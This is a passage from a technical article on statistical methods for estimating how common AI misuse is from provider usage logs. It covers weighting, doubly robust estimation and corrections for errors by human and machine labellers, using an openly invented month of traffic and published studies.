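ln(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = α + β × flagⱼ + u(languageⱼ) + v(productⱼ)

The language effects u and the product effects v each follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the analyst estimates how wide the curves are. If the log has thousands of records in one language, with plenty of misuse among them, its estimated rate stays close to the observed one. If it has only a few, the estimate moves towards the average for all languages. The analyst then weights each group's predicted rate by the group's share of traffic:

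θ̂ = Σ (Nⱼ/N) p̂ⱼ

The method requires the provider's count for every combination of flag, language and product. Valliant includes it among model-based estimators and mentions its use in forecasting elections from unrepresentative polls.

A Bayesian analyst also needs a prior, a distribution describing which rates are plausible before anyone looks at the labels. When misuse is rare, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. Suppose the 980,000 unflagged conversations fall into 100 equal groups, the log has 50 records from each, and the five cases of misuse are in five different groups. In a simplified calculation, the prior acts like imaginary records added to each group, as in Datta and Polson's estimator. A uniform prior adds one case of misuse and one other record to each group, and a Jeffreys prior, another common default, adds half of each.

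| Prior for each unflagged group | Estimated rate, group with no misuse | Estimated rate, group with one case | Prevalence in all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% | 0.298% |
| Uniform | 1.9% | 3.8% | 2.18% |
| Jeffreys | 0.98% | 2.9% | 1.26% |
| Centred on 0.1%, worth 100 records | 0.07% | 0.73% | 0.298% |
| Centred on 0.1%, worth 1,000 records | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.298% |

The uniform prior adds 100 imaginary cases to the five real ones, which makes the overall estimate about seven times too high. Both default priors are sensible for a single small sample. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* reports that they give much more reliable intervals than the usual bell-curve formula when a proportion is near zero. It also says that priors matter little in large samples, but a log with 5,000 unflagged records and only five cases among them is small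 for this purpose.

A multilevel model avoids most of the problem by estimating the centre of the prior from all the groups together, which gives 0.1% here. The estimated overall prevalence stays at 0.298% whether the prior is worth 100 records or 1,000. The estimates for individual groups still depend on the prior's weight. A group with one case has an estimated rate of 0.73% under the weaker prior and 0.19% under the stronger one, and five cases spread over 100 groups provide very little evidence about which prior is better. An analyst who reports a low rate for a language with no observed misuse should therefore show how the rate changes under other reasonable priors.

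MRP doesn't correct for informative sampling within groups. If, in every group, user reports made unflagged misuse five times as likely to be logged, the overall estimate would again be about 0.69%.

### The dispute over relying on models

Statisticians have argued about Royall's approach for decades, mostly in the context of surveys with known selection probabilities. Many of their arguments depend on those probabilities being known.

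Royall wants analysts to judge an estimate by the sample they have, and calls the usual definition of bias misleading for this purpose because it depends on samples that nobody drew. Suppose a provider draws 10,000 conversations uniformly and 230 of them are flagged, when the expected number is 200. About one draw in fifty would contain at least that many. The raw share of misuse is unbiased on average over all possible draws, but in this one it would be about 0.33%. An analyst who knows that the classifier flags 2% of traffic can see that this is too high because the sample contains too many flagged conversations. Poststratification corrects for the excess and brings the estimate back to 0.298%.

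Valliant gives a more formal version of this argument for models. In a random sample, the analyst knows the chance of every possible selection, and those chances don't depend on the quantity of interest. The analyst therefore learns nothing about that quantity from which records were selected, and should treat the selection as fixed. The argument requires a known sampling rule. In a log that includes user reports, a conversation's selection is itself evidence of misuse.

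Hansen, Madow and Tepping made the best-known case against Royall in 1983 by simulating a population that differed slightly from the one his model described. Brewer calls the difference undetectable by most standards, yet it substantially distorted the model-based results. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, warns that such differences can make model-based results very poor in large samples, since more records needn't reduce the bias.

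A usage log can have the same problem. Suppose new accounts produce one-eighth of the unflagged conversations and have a misuse rate of 0.24%, while older accounts have a rate of 0.08%, so the average is still 0.1%. The provider samples 2,500 unflagged conversations from each type of account and finds six cases of misuse among the new accounts and two among the older ones. If the rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so an analyst might reasonably leave account age out of the model. The model would then predict 1,568 cases among the unflagged conversations instead of 980.

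That error of 588 cases is about one standard error. With ten times as many records, the error would be the same size but would equal about 3.4 standard errors. An analyst who knew the inclusion probabilities could use weights of 49 and 343 to get 6 × 49 + 2 × 343 = 980 without deciding whether account age matters.

One answer is to draw a balanced sample, which matches the population on the averages of known characteristics. In 1970 Royall had instead recommended taking the largest units, which gives the most precise estimate if his model is exactly right. According to Brewer, Royall withdrew this advice by 1973 and went on to suggest balanced samples. Brewer thinks the obvious reply to Hansen and colleagues was that a balanced sample would have prevented the distortion. In the example, a balanced sample of 5,000 conversations would contain 625 from new accounts and 4,375 from older ones.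 It would have about five cases in total, and the model without account age would be right on average. The provider could arrange this before sampling, but an outsider with a finished log could not.

Chambers replies that Hansen and colleagues used their model despite signs in the data that it was failing. The log with ten times as many records would contain about 60 cases from new accounts and 20 from older ones, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. A larger log thus makes the bias more serious but also easier to find. This reply works only if the log records account age. Otherwise, the analyst sees 80 cases in 50,000 unflagged records and can't compare new accounts with older ones.

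As Valliant notes, Hansen and colleagues used an ignorable design in which every selected unit responded. They could therefore recommend the design-based estimate as a safer alternative to a model-based one. Their simulation is still a good reason to distrust models of a log with unknown sampling probabilities, but the design-based estimate isn't available for such a log.

Royall's broader reply does apply to such a log. He rejects what he calls the Randomization Principle, the view that only deliberate random selection can justify statistical inference. He argues that this principle, applied consistently, would also rule out inference from observational studies, which statisticians accept in other areas. If he is right, an analyst may use a model even when nobody knows how the log's records were selected, though any particular model could still be wrong.

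The model-assisted approach, which Särndal helped to develop, combines a model with known probabilities:

T̂ = Σ ŷᵢ + Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/πᵢ

The first sum adds up the model's predictions for the whole population, and the second uses the sampled records to correct them. Rao explains that, in large samples, the result is close to the truth even if the model is wrong. For instance, the poor model that gives every conversation a 5.05% probability of misuse predicts 50,500 cases in total. The 5,000 flagged records contain 247.5 more cases than predicted, and the 5,000 unflagged records contain 247.5 fewer. With weights of 4 and 196, the corrections are +990 and −48,510, which bring the total to exactly 2,980.

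Chambers quotes Brewer's comparison of this approach to wearing both a belt and braces. The model is the belt, and the inclusion probabilities are the braces, which protect the estimate if the model is wrong. But that protection depends on having the right inclusion probabilities. If the provider discloses a rate of 0.51% for unflagged conversations and doesn't mention the user reports, the corrected estimate is again 0.69%. Chambers also objects that protection against bias doesn't guarantee precision, which was the problem in Basu's elephant example. Särndal doesn't expect the two schools to agree completely, though he thinks each now borrows usefully from the other.

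Roderick Little would use a Bayesian model but judge it partly by how it performs in repeated sampling, an approach he calls calibrated Bayes. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas* argues that the model must include the features of the sampling design, with groups and weights as predictors and clusters as levels. *To model or not to model?* adds that such models should make only weak assumptions about the form of the relationship. In the example with new and older accounts, the model would include account age under Little's rule because the provider sampled by it, whether or not the difference between six cases and two was statistically significant. The prediction would then be close to 980, unless a strong prior pulled the two rates closer together.

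An analyst can follow this rule only by knowing which characteristics the provider sampled on. If selection may also have depended on misuse itself, the analyst needs a second model alongside the one for misuse:

p(y, s | z) = p(y | z) × p(s | y, z)

The last factor describes how selection depended on the labels, but the log doesn't contain the labels of records that weren't selected. *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* credits a 1978 paper by Rubin with a Bayesian reason for sampling at random, which is that the analyst then doesn't have to model selection.

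## Can the missing probabilities be estimated?

An analyst can often estimate the inclusion probabilities by comparing the log with the traffic it came from. If the log holds 5,000 flagged conversations and the provider reports 20,000 for that month, each had about a 25% chance of selection. Without a full count, the analyst can use a reference sample, which is a second sample with known inclusion probabilities that records some of the same characteristics as the log. It needn't contain misuse labels. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, call this approach quasi-randomization. The analyst treats the log as if a random draw had produced it and models the probabilities of that draw. The inverse of an estimated probability is a pseudo-weight, which the analyst uses like an ordinary survey weight.

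### Fitting a model of selection

Suppose the provider draws 10,000 of the month's conversations uniformly and releases only whether the classifier flagged each one. About 200 would be flagged. An analyst might pool this reference sample with the log and calculate the probability that each kind of record came from the log. That probability is 5,000 out of 5,200, or 96%, for flagged records and 5,000 out of 14,800, or 34%, for unflagged ones. These probabilities also depend on the size of the reference sample, so they are not inclusion probabilities. Using them as inclusion probabilities would give an estimated prevalence of 2.67%, nine times the true value.

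Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, criticize earlier work for pooling samples in this way and propose a method that avoids the error. It starts with a selection model, for example

ln(πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)) = α₀ + α₁ × flagᵢ

where πᵢ is record i's chance of entering the log, flagᵢ is 1 for a flagged record and 0 otherwise, and α₀ and α₁ are unknown coefficients. The analyst chooses the coefficients that maximize

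ℓ* = Σ_L ln(πᵢ / (1 − πᵢ)) + Σ_R dᵢ ln(1 − πᵢ)

The first sum runs over the log, L, and the second over the reference sample, R. Each reference record has a weight dᵢ, the inverse of its known inclusion probability, which is 100 here. If the analyst had the flag for every conversation, the second sum would run over the whole month without weights, and ℓ* would be an ordinary log-likelihood. The weighted sum is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of that full-month sum, so ℓ* is called a pseudo-likelihood.

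For flagged conversations, ℓ* reduces to 5,000 ln(π/(1 − π)) + 20,000 ln(1 − π), which is largest when π is 5,000/20,000, or 0.25. The same calculation for unflagged conversations gives 5,000/980,000, or 0.0051. The pseudo-weights are therefore 4 and 196, the same as the true weights, and the estimated prevalence is 0.298%.

The number of flagged conversations in a real reference sample would typically differ from 200 by about 14, which would move the estimate by 0.014 percentage points. This variation raises the standard error only from 0.044 to 0.046 points. Even a reference sample of 1,000 conversations would give a standard error of about 0.062 points.

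Elliott and Valliant instead multiply a record's chance of entering the reference sample by the odds that a pooled record with the same characteristics comes from the log. For flagged conversations, this is 0.01 × 5,000/200, again 0.25. Elliott presents the formula as an approximation for small sampling fractions, whereas Yang, Kim and Song (2019), in *Doubly Robust Inference when Combining Probability and Non-probability Samples with High-dimensional Data*, write that the log needn't be small. In this example, whether the log must be small depends on how the analyst treats duplicates. About 50 of the 200 flagged reference conversations would also be in the log. Keeping both copies gives 0.25, but deleting the duplicates from the reference sample gives 0.33.

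The formula also requires the reference sample's inclusion probability for every record in the log. These probabilities are easy to get if the reference sample is uniform. Otherwise the analyst may have to model them too. Rafei, Elliott and Flannagan (2022) warn in *Robust Model-based Inference for Non-Probability Samples* that a mistake in that model can leave the final estimate biased.

### When weighting and prediction give different answers

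With one selection probability and one misuse rate for each group, weighting gives the same answer as poststratification. A group's pseudo-weight is its number of conversations in the traffic divided by its number in the log. Multiplying this weight by the group's number of misuse cases in the log gives the group's traffic times its observed misuse rate, which is what poststratification calculates. The two methods agree whatever the labels are, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

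Weighting and prediction can give different estimates when the selection model and the outcome model (the model that predicts misuse) use different characteristics. In the earlier example with six unflagged cases of misuse from new accounts and two from older ones, the correct weights of 49 and 343 gave 980 cases, but an outcome model that ignored account age predicted 1,568. If the selection model ignores account age instead, every unflagged record gets a weight of 196, and weighting gives 1,568.

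A doubly robust estimator uses both models:

θ̂ = (1/N) [ Σ_R dᵢm̂ᵢ + Σ_L (yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)/π̂ᵢ ]

N is the number of conversations in the population, m̂ᵢ is the outcome model's predicted probability that record i is misuse, yᵢ is the record's label, and π̂ᵢ is its estimated inclusion probability. This is the model-assisted estimator with estimated inclusion probabilities in place of known ones and the reference sample in place of the full population. If N is unknown, the analyst can divide each sum by the total of its own weights. The estimated numbers of unflagged cases are as follows.

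| Account age included in | Weighting | Prediction | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Selection model only | 980 | 1,568 | 980 |
| Outcome model only | 1,568 | 980 | 980 |
| Neither model | 1,568 | 1,568 | 1,568 |

In the second row, the outcome model expects four cases from each type of account. The new accounts have two more and the older ones two fewer, so the corrections are 2 × 49 and −2 × 343. Adding them to 1,568 gives 980. In the third row, the predictions match the observed cases for each type of account, so both corrections are zero and the wrong weights don't affect the estimate.

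Yang and colleagues' formula for the bias explains this pattern. In large samples, the bias is the average over all records of

(πᵢ/πᵢ* − 1) × (mᵢ − mᵢ*)

where πᵢ and mᵢ are the true probabilities of selection and misuse, and the starred values are those that the fitted models approach as the data grow. If the selection model is right, the first factor is zero for every record. If the outcome model is right, the second is. Either way the estimator is consistent, meaning that it approaches the true prevalence as the samples grow.

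If both models are wrong, the products usually don't cancel. In the last row, new accounts were four times as likely to enter the log as the selection model implies, and their misuse rate is 0.08 percentage points higher than the outcome model predicts. Over 122,500 conversations, this adds 3 × 0.0008 × 122,500 = 294 cases. For older accounts both factors are negative, so their product adds another 294, for a total error of 588. Smaller errors cause less bias. If the first factor is never more than 10% and the predictions are never off by more than 10%, the bias is at most 1% of the prevalence.

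### Testing the assumptions on usage logs

Chen and colleagues assume that selection is ignorable, that every record has a positive inclusion probability, and that records are selected independently of one another.

Selection is not ignorable in the earlier example where user reports made unflagged misuse five times as likely to enter the log. The selection model assigns every unflagged conversation a selection probability of 0.51%, and the outcome model's misuse rate is estimated from the same records, so the doubly robust estimator gives 0.69%, the same as poststratification. Using two models helps when one of them has the wrong form or leaves out a recorded characteristic, but it can't correct for an unrecorded cause of selection.

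Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, calls the requirement that every unit have a positive probability of selection potentially problematic in practice. In a usage log, violations of this requirement may be invisible. Suppose 8,000 of the 20,000 flagged conversations come from customers with zero-retention agreements, so the provider can't keep them, and the sample contains 5,000 of the other 12,000. Those 12,000 had a 42% chance of selection and the 8,000 had none, but dividing 5,000 by the published count of 20,000 gives 25% for all of them. The resulting estimate is correct only if misuse is as common among the 8,000 as among the 12,000. Using a count of only the retained conversations would give the right probabilities, but the estimate would then cover only those conversations.

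Selecting whole accounts violates the independence assumption, which Wu also questions for clustered selection. If selection doesn't depend on what the accounts do, the main problem is an inaccurate standard error, as it is when the selection probabilities are known. An analyst with account identifiers can get a better standard error by repeatedly resampling whole accounts.

Selecting accounts because of their flags can also bias the estimate. Suppose half of the 980 unflagged misuse cases, but only 2% of other unflagged conversations, come from accounts that also have a flagged conversation. The provider keeps every conversation from 25% of the accounts with a flagged conversation and from 0.5% of all other accounts. About 125 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations in the log would then be misuse, a rate of 1.3% instead of 0.1%. Pseudo-weights based only on each conversation's own flag would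 give a prevalence of 1.45%, nearly five times too high. The analyst could correct this if each record showed whether its account had any flagged conversation and the provider published the matching traffic count.

### Simulations and real surveys

Chen and colleagues simulated a population of 20,000 and repeatedly drew a sample of about 500 with unequal probabilities that they treated as unknown, plus a reference sample of about 1,000. The unweighted average was 28% too high. Weighting with the correct selection model reduced the error to less than 0.5%. When they left one of four characteristics out of the selection model, the weighted estimate was about 24.5% too high, but the doubly robust estimate was off by less than 0.2%. When they left it out of the outcome model instead, the prediction-based estimate was 24.5% too high and the doubly robust estimate was again almost exactly right.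 They didn't test leaving it out of both models.

Yang and colleagues also tested that case. When at least one model was right, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When both were wrong, coverage fell to 88% for a continuous outcome and 43% for a yes/no outcome. Misuse is a yes/no outcome, but coverage for usage logs could differ from 43% because it depends on how wrong the models are.

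Chen and colleagues also analysed 9,301 volunteer respondents whom eight vendors had supplied to the Pew Research Center, using different and unknown recruitment methods. Before adjustment, 21% took part in school groups. The Current Population Survey, a large American government survey, served as one of the reference samples. After adjusting for age, education and other basic characteristics, the three methods gave 20.7%, 20.6% and 20.7%. When Chen and colleagues added further characteristics, including whether people did volunteer work, the estimates fell to between 13.1% and 13.7%. About 51% of the Pew respondents had done volunteer work, compared with 25% in the government survey. The first three estimates agreed because all three methods were missing the same information, although Chen and colleagues took such close agreement as a sign that the models fitted reasonably well.

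Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly robust integration of nonprobability and probability survey data*, estimated the share of British men aged 18 to 44 who had had a male sexual partner in the past five years. Their study is the most relevant to rare misuse because they could compare the adjusted estimate with one from a random sample.

| Data and adjustment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Online volunteers, unadjusted | 10.9% |
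| Online volunteers, doubly robust with basic demographics | 11.0% |
| Online volunteers, doubly robust with 14 characteristics | 3.6% |
| Random sample | 3.2% |

The 14 characteristics included sexual identity, attitudes and behaviour, and several were closely related to the outcome. The random sample is an imperfect benchmark because only 58% of those invited responded, but the improvement is far larger than the remaining gap. For a usage log, language and product are probably equivalent to basic demographics, and the classifier's risk score is closer to sexual identity. Adjusting without the score may therefore achieve very little.

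Seaman and colleagues also had outcome data for the random sample, so they could average the estimate from that sample with the doubly robust one. This reduced the standard error from about 0.33 percentage points to 0.28. A provider with a small labelled audit sample could do the same, but averaging helps only if selection into the log was ignorable.

Misuse may be much rarer than 3%, and small proportions cause further trouble. To stop a few very large pseudo-weights from dominating the estimate, Rafei and colleagues use the estimated selection probability as a predictor in an outcome model, and then predict the outcome for a whole synthetic population. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples*, point out that doubly robust estimates can even fall below 0% or above 100%. Their solution gives each log record a positive share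 pᵢ, chosen to maximize

Σ_L wᵢ ln pᵢ

where wᵢ is the record's pseudo-weight divided by the sum of all the pseudo-weights. The shares must add up to 1, and the average prediction they give, Σ_L pᵢm̂ᵢ, must match the weighted average prediction in the reference sample. The estimate is Σ_L pᵢyᵢ, which can't leave the range from 0% to 100%. In the invented log the pseudo-weights already meet both conditions, so the estimate remains 0.298%.

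The tests of the method used a prevalence of 10%, with 200 records in each sample. When the selection model was wrong, the intervals contained the truth about 55% of the time if they ignored the outcome model, and 94% of the time if they used a correct one. When both models were right, the usual bell-curve interval was too low in 7% of samples and too high in 0.4%, while the new method's interval was too low in 4.7% and too high in 1.4%. The new method would probably also help at a prevalence of 0.3%, but a uniform sample of 200 records would usually contain no misuse.

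### If selection depends on misuse itself

*Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) covers informative selection. As Seaman and colleagues describe the method, its selection model includes the outcome as well as the recorded characteristics. This requires a characteristic that helps predict the outcome but is unrelated to selection, given the outcome and the other characteristics.

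For example, the provider might build a second classifier after compiling the log and run it over the log and the full traffic. Return to the version in which user reports bring 25 unflagged misuse cases into the log instead of 5. Suppose the new classifier marks 20 of those 25 cases, or 80%, and about 1% of the other unflagged records. If selection didn't depend on these marks except through misuse, both rates also hold outside the log. The new classifier marks 1.079% of all unflagged traffic, so the share of misuse there is

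(1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%

This is the true rate, which poststratification had overestimated at 0.5%. But the 1% comes from only about 50 marked records, and seven more, which could easily occur by chance, would make the estimate negative. The assumption may also fail, because conspicuous misuse could be easier both for users to report and for the new classifier to detect.

*Double machine learning for sample selection models* (2020) mentions the condition used above, but it relies mainly on an instrument, which is a variable that affects selection and, given the recorded characteristics, has no connection with the outcome. For example, a provider might keep far more conversations on randomly chosen days. If it kept nearly all conversations on those days, the raw share of misuse among them would need little correction, and comparing those days with the others would show how selective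 the usual sampling rule was. However, a provider that had recorded such an experiment would probably have recorded its sampling rule too.

### Reference data without the conversations

A provider can make pseudo-weights possible without releasing any text from the unsampled traffic. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues gives a version of the selection model that needs only totals. The analyst chooses the coefficients so that the weighted log reproduces the known total of each characteristic:

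Σ_L xᵢ/πᵢ = Σ_U xᵢ

where xᵢ contains the characteristics of record i and U is the whole population. The provider could publish monthly totals by flag, product, language and band of risk scores, and attach the same fields to the log. Separate totals for each characteristic would expose less than a full cross-table, in which some cells might contain a single account. The cost is that the analyst could no longer check how the characteristics combine.

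The provider could also publish shares of traffic instead of totals and add a little random noise. In the invented month, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the flagged share would change the estimated prevalence by only about 0.01 points. Publishing detailed score bands is riskier because people trying to evade the classifier might learn from changes in the bands.

Outsiders have no good substitute for these totals. They could weight a log to match published statistics on topics or languages, but such characteristics may be only weakly related to misuse, and the statistics may leave out banned accounts. They could run their own classifier on the log, but not on the provider's full traffic. Another public log with unknown inclusion probabilities can't serve as the reference sample, because weighting the first log to resemble it would copy its selection bias. A random survey of the public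 could measure how often different kinds of people use a chatbot, though people who misuse it have reason to hide that.

Rafei and colleagues worked with data on American car crashes that tend to over-represent severely injured occupants, much as a usage log over-represents flagged conversations. They could try to correct this skew because a national random sample of crashes recorded many of the same characteristics. For AI misuse, only the provider could supply an equivalent random sample.

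## How do labelling errors change the estimate?

Even with correct weights, an estimate of rare misuse can be several times too high if the labeller wrongly marks one ordinary conversation in a hundred. Two rates describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity, s, is the share of misuse records that it marks as misuse, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of other records that it wrongly marks. If θ is the true prevalence, the labeller marks a share of all records equal to

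p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose an AI system labels the invented month's conversations with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It would mark 2,682 of the 2,980 misuse conversations and 9,970 of the 997,020 others, so a perfectly weighted sample would give an estimate of 1.27% instead of the true 0.298%. Nearly four in five of the marked conversations would not be misuse.

These mistakes raise the raw share of misuse in the log only slightly, from 5.05% to 5.5%. But about 50 of the false marks are on unflagged records, which each have a weight of 196.

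### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which two epidemiologists published in 1978:

θ̂ = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the correct rates, this is (1.265% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.298%. If the analyst takes the false positive rate to be 0.9%, the estimate is 0.41%, and at 1.1% it is 0.19%. Any assumed false positive rate above 1.27% gives a negative estimate. Sensitivity matters much less. Taking it to be 80% instead of 90% gives 0.34%.

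To estimate the false positive rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would need about 38,000 conversations that they knew to be innocent. Even if the analyst knew both rates exactly, the corrected estimate from the invented log would have a standard error of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.044 for perfect labels, because the number of false marks in the log varies by chance. Its 95% interval would include zero.

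The denominator, s − f, measures labeller quality and is called Youden's J. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides every error by J. The labeller in this example has a very good J of 0.89, but that doesn't help with its false positive rate, which is more than three times the prevalence.

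### Adding human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the labeller's average error directly. An AI system labels all the records, people label a random subset, and the analyst computes

θ̂ = average machine label over all records + average of (human label − machine label) in the subset

Suppose the system labels all million conversations, and people also label 10,000 of them, drawn uniformly at random. The system marks 1.265% of the million as misuse. Among the 10,000, it marks about 127, while people find about 30 cases of misuse. The correction is (30 − 127)/10,000, or about −0.97 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to about 0.3%. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the method stays valid however bad the system's labels are, provided that the subset labelled by people represents the same population and was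 not used to train the system.

For misuse this rare, though, plain PPI is less precise than ignoring the machine labels altogether. The roughly 100 false marks in the subset vary by chance more than the 30 real cases do. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the influence of the machine labels:

θ̂ = average human label + λ × (average machine label over all records − average machine label in the subset)

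Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The analyst chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, and here that λ is about 0.21.

| Method, with 10,000 uniform human labels | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the human labels | 0.113 |
| PPI | 0.101 |
| Human labels only | 0.055 |
| PPI++ | 0.049 |

All four are less precise than the invented log's 0.044, which also uses 10,000 human labels but draws half of them from flagged conversations. In this example, using a classifier to choose which conversations people label improves precision more than adding machine labels afterwards.

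In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same order among the three corrections. They used 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. A random tenth of the votes served as the human-labelled subset, and GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judged the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with PPI and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. Without correction, the intervals never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. The lowest prevalence in their simulations was 10%, so they didn't test anything as rare as misuse.

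PPI in its basic form needs a uniform subset. Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the chance of human review vary between records. It gives each record a corrected label

ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

where ĝᵢ is a prediction based on the machine label and other features, yᵢ is the human label, Rᵢ is 1 if people reviewed the record and 0 if they didn't, and πᵢ is its chance of review. The average corrected label estimates the prevalence. This is the model-assisted estimator again, with the machine labels supplying the predictions.

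In the invented month, the machine labels add up to 12,652 cases. Suppose people review the 10,000 records in the log. Among the flagged records, they find five more cases than the machine marked, which adds 5 × 4 = 20. Among the unflagged records, they find about 49 fewer, which subtracts about 9,692 and brings the total to 2,980.

This calculation uses the weights of 4 and 196. An analyst who didn't know them and treated the log as a uniform subset would get an average correction of only −0.44 percentage points and an estimate of 0.82%, nearly three times the true rate. Egami and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of human review is known and above zero for every record. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends PPI to subsets whose recorded characteristics differ from those of the other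 records. That helps only if review is ignorable given those characteristics. Song and colleagues warn that every method is biased if it isn't, including using human labels alone.

### When people review only suspicious records

Suppose people review all 20,000 flagged conversations and none of the others. The unflagged ones then have no chance of review, so DSL can't correct the 9,790 false marks among them, and the estimate stays at 1.27%.

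Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. To evaluate a screening test, they need to know which patients have the disease, but doctors are more likely to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients who screened positive. The same bias would arise if reviewers checked every conversation that the AI system marked but only a random 1% of the rest. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a method for correcting verification bias in 1983.

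| | Misuse | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Marked (all reviewed) | 2,682 | 9,970 |
| Not marked | 298 | 987,050 |
| Not marked and reviewed | 3 | 9,870 |

Among the reviewed conversations, the system appears to have a sensitivity of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 50%, but the true figures are 90% and 1%. Begg and Greenes assume that whether a case is verified doesn't depend on its true status, once the test result and other recorded characteristics are accounted for. The analyst can then poststratify by test result. Here, counting each reviewed conversation from the unmarked group 100 times restores both rates. If reviewers had read no unmarked conversations, sensitivity would appear to be 100% and no weighting could correct it.

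The assumption fails if people decide what to review using something that nobody recorded. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) simulates this for a model that predicts acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, from heart recordings. In the simulation, doctors' decisions to test depended on the model's input and a second factor. Weighting by the input alone made no difference, but adding the second factor to the weights substantially improved the predictions. In a provider's review queue, the second factor could be a colleague's hunch that a conversation should be escalated.

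Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, applied a correction of this kind to 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force. A language model found at least some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of incidents. The researchers then reviewed 250 segments of text, chosen to cover the model's different labels, and accepted only 16 of the 34 that it had labelled as strong evidence of substance misuse. The model had often treated a single instance of drug use as a long-term problem, or confused alcohol with drugs. The researchers used the review to estimate how often each machine label should change, and applied those rates to all 3,850 segments. This lowered the estimate for substance misuse to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%, and the estimate for homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

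The direction of these corrections is convincing, but their size depends on how well the reviewed segments represent others with the same label. Relins and Birks checked every selected segment for all four problems they were studying, so many of the segments they checked for missed substance misuse had been selected because the model found signs of another problem, such as homelessness. Those segments may differ from the ones in which the model found nothing. The reviewers also judged each segment against the model's label, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

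### Error rates that vary across the traffic

The Rogan–Gladen correction also requires error rates that apply to the traffic being studied. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 5% of innocent flagged conversations as misuse, because they look suspicious, and 1% of innocent unflagged ones. Measured on the invented log without weights, the false positive rate would be 2.9% and the corrected prevalence would be −1.8%. With weights of 4 and 196, the false positive rate is 1.07% and the corrected prevalence is 0.298%. Validating a labeller therefore requires the same sampling information as estimating prevalence.

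An error rate that is correct on average can still distort comparisons between groups whose error rates differ. In *“You” Is Not Toxic* (2026), Yue and Vance studied 1.25 million human-labelled comments on news articles. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, wrongly flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain the word "you", and 51% of those that contained it four or more times. People replying deep in a thread say "you" more often. Toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply in Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points in the human labels.

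Correcting for Haiku's average error rates increased the false rise to 2.02 points. For a trend, the correction divides by s − f, which is about 0.46 here. That would undo the effect of errors that were equally common at every depth, but it magnifies the effect of errors that become more common with depth. Yue and Vance simulated corrections based on 2,000 uniformly drawn human labels for 471 combinations of labeller, dataset and trend. In the median combination, the corrected 95% intervals never contained the true trend.

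These results concern trends. For a single overall prevalence, a uniform validation sample from the same traffic would give the right average error rates. In conversations between people and chatbots, the word "you" did not raise Haiku's false positive rate, so this bias may not affect usage logs, but others could. Suppose a security breach in the news prompts many innocent questions about hacking, and the labeller's false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.2%. If the analyst keeps using 1%, prevalence will appear to rise from 0.298% to 0.52% even though misuse has not increased.

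A new AI model can cause the same problem by changing how the answers read. Fiedler used language models to grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much worse at judging the first model's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for the second model's. PPI++, with separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but overestimated the difference. A provider that labels conversations with a language model, as Pinterest does with posts, would need fresh human labels whenever its traffic or models changed substantially.

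### Estimating error rates without human labels

A model-based alternative is to have the AI system label each record several times and infer its error rates from how often its labels for the same record disagree. The standard version, a latent class model, treats the true label as unknown and assumes that repeated labels are independent given the true label. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested that assumption on 52,500 judgments in which seven language models checked whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer.

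Ten ratings by one model were far from independent. When half of the answers were correct, they carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A model that mistakes a security lesson for an attack will probably repeat the mistake in its other nine ratings, and the latent class model will treat that agreement as evidence that the label is right. The latent class model's 95% intervals for the false positive rate missed the value from the human labels in all 42 settings.

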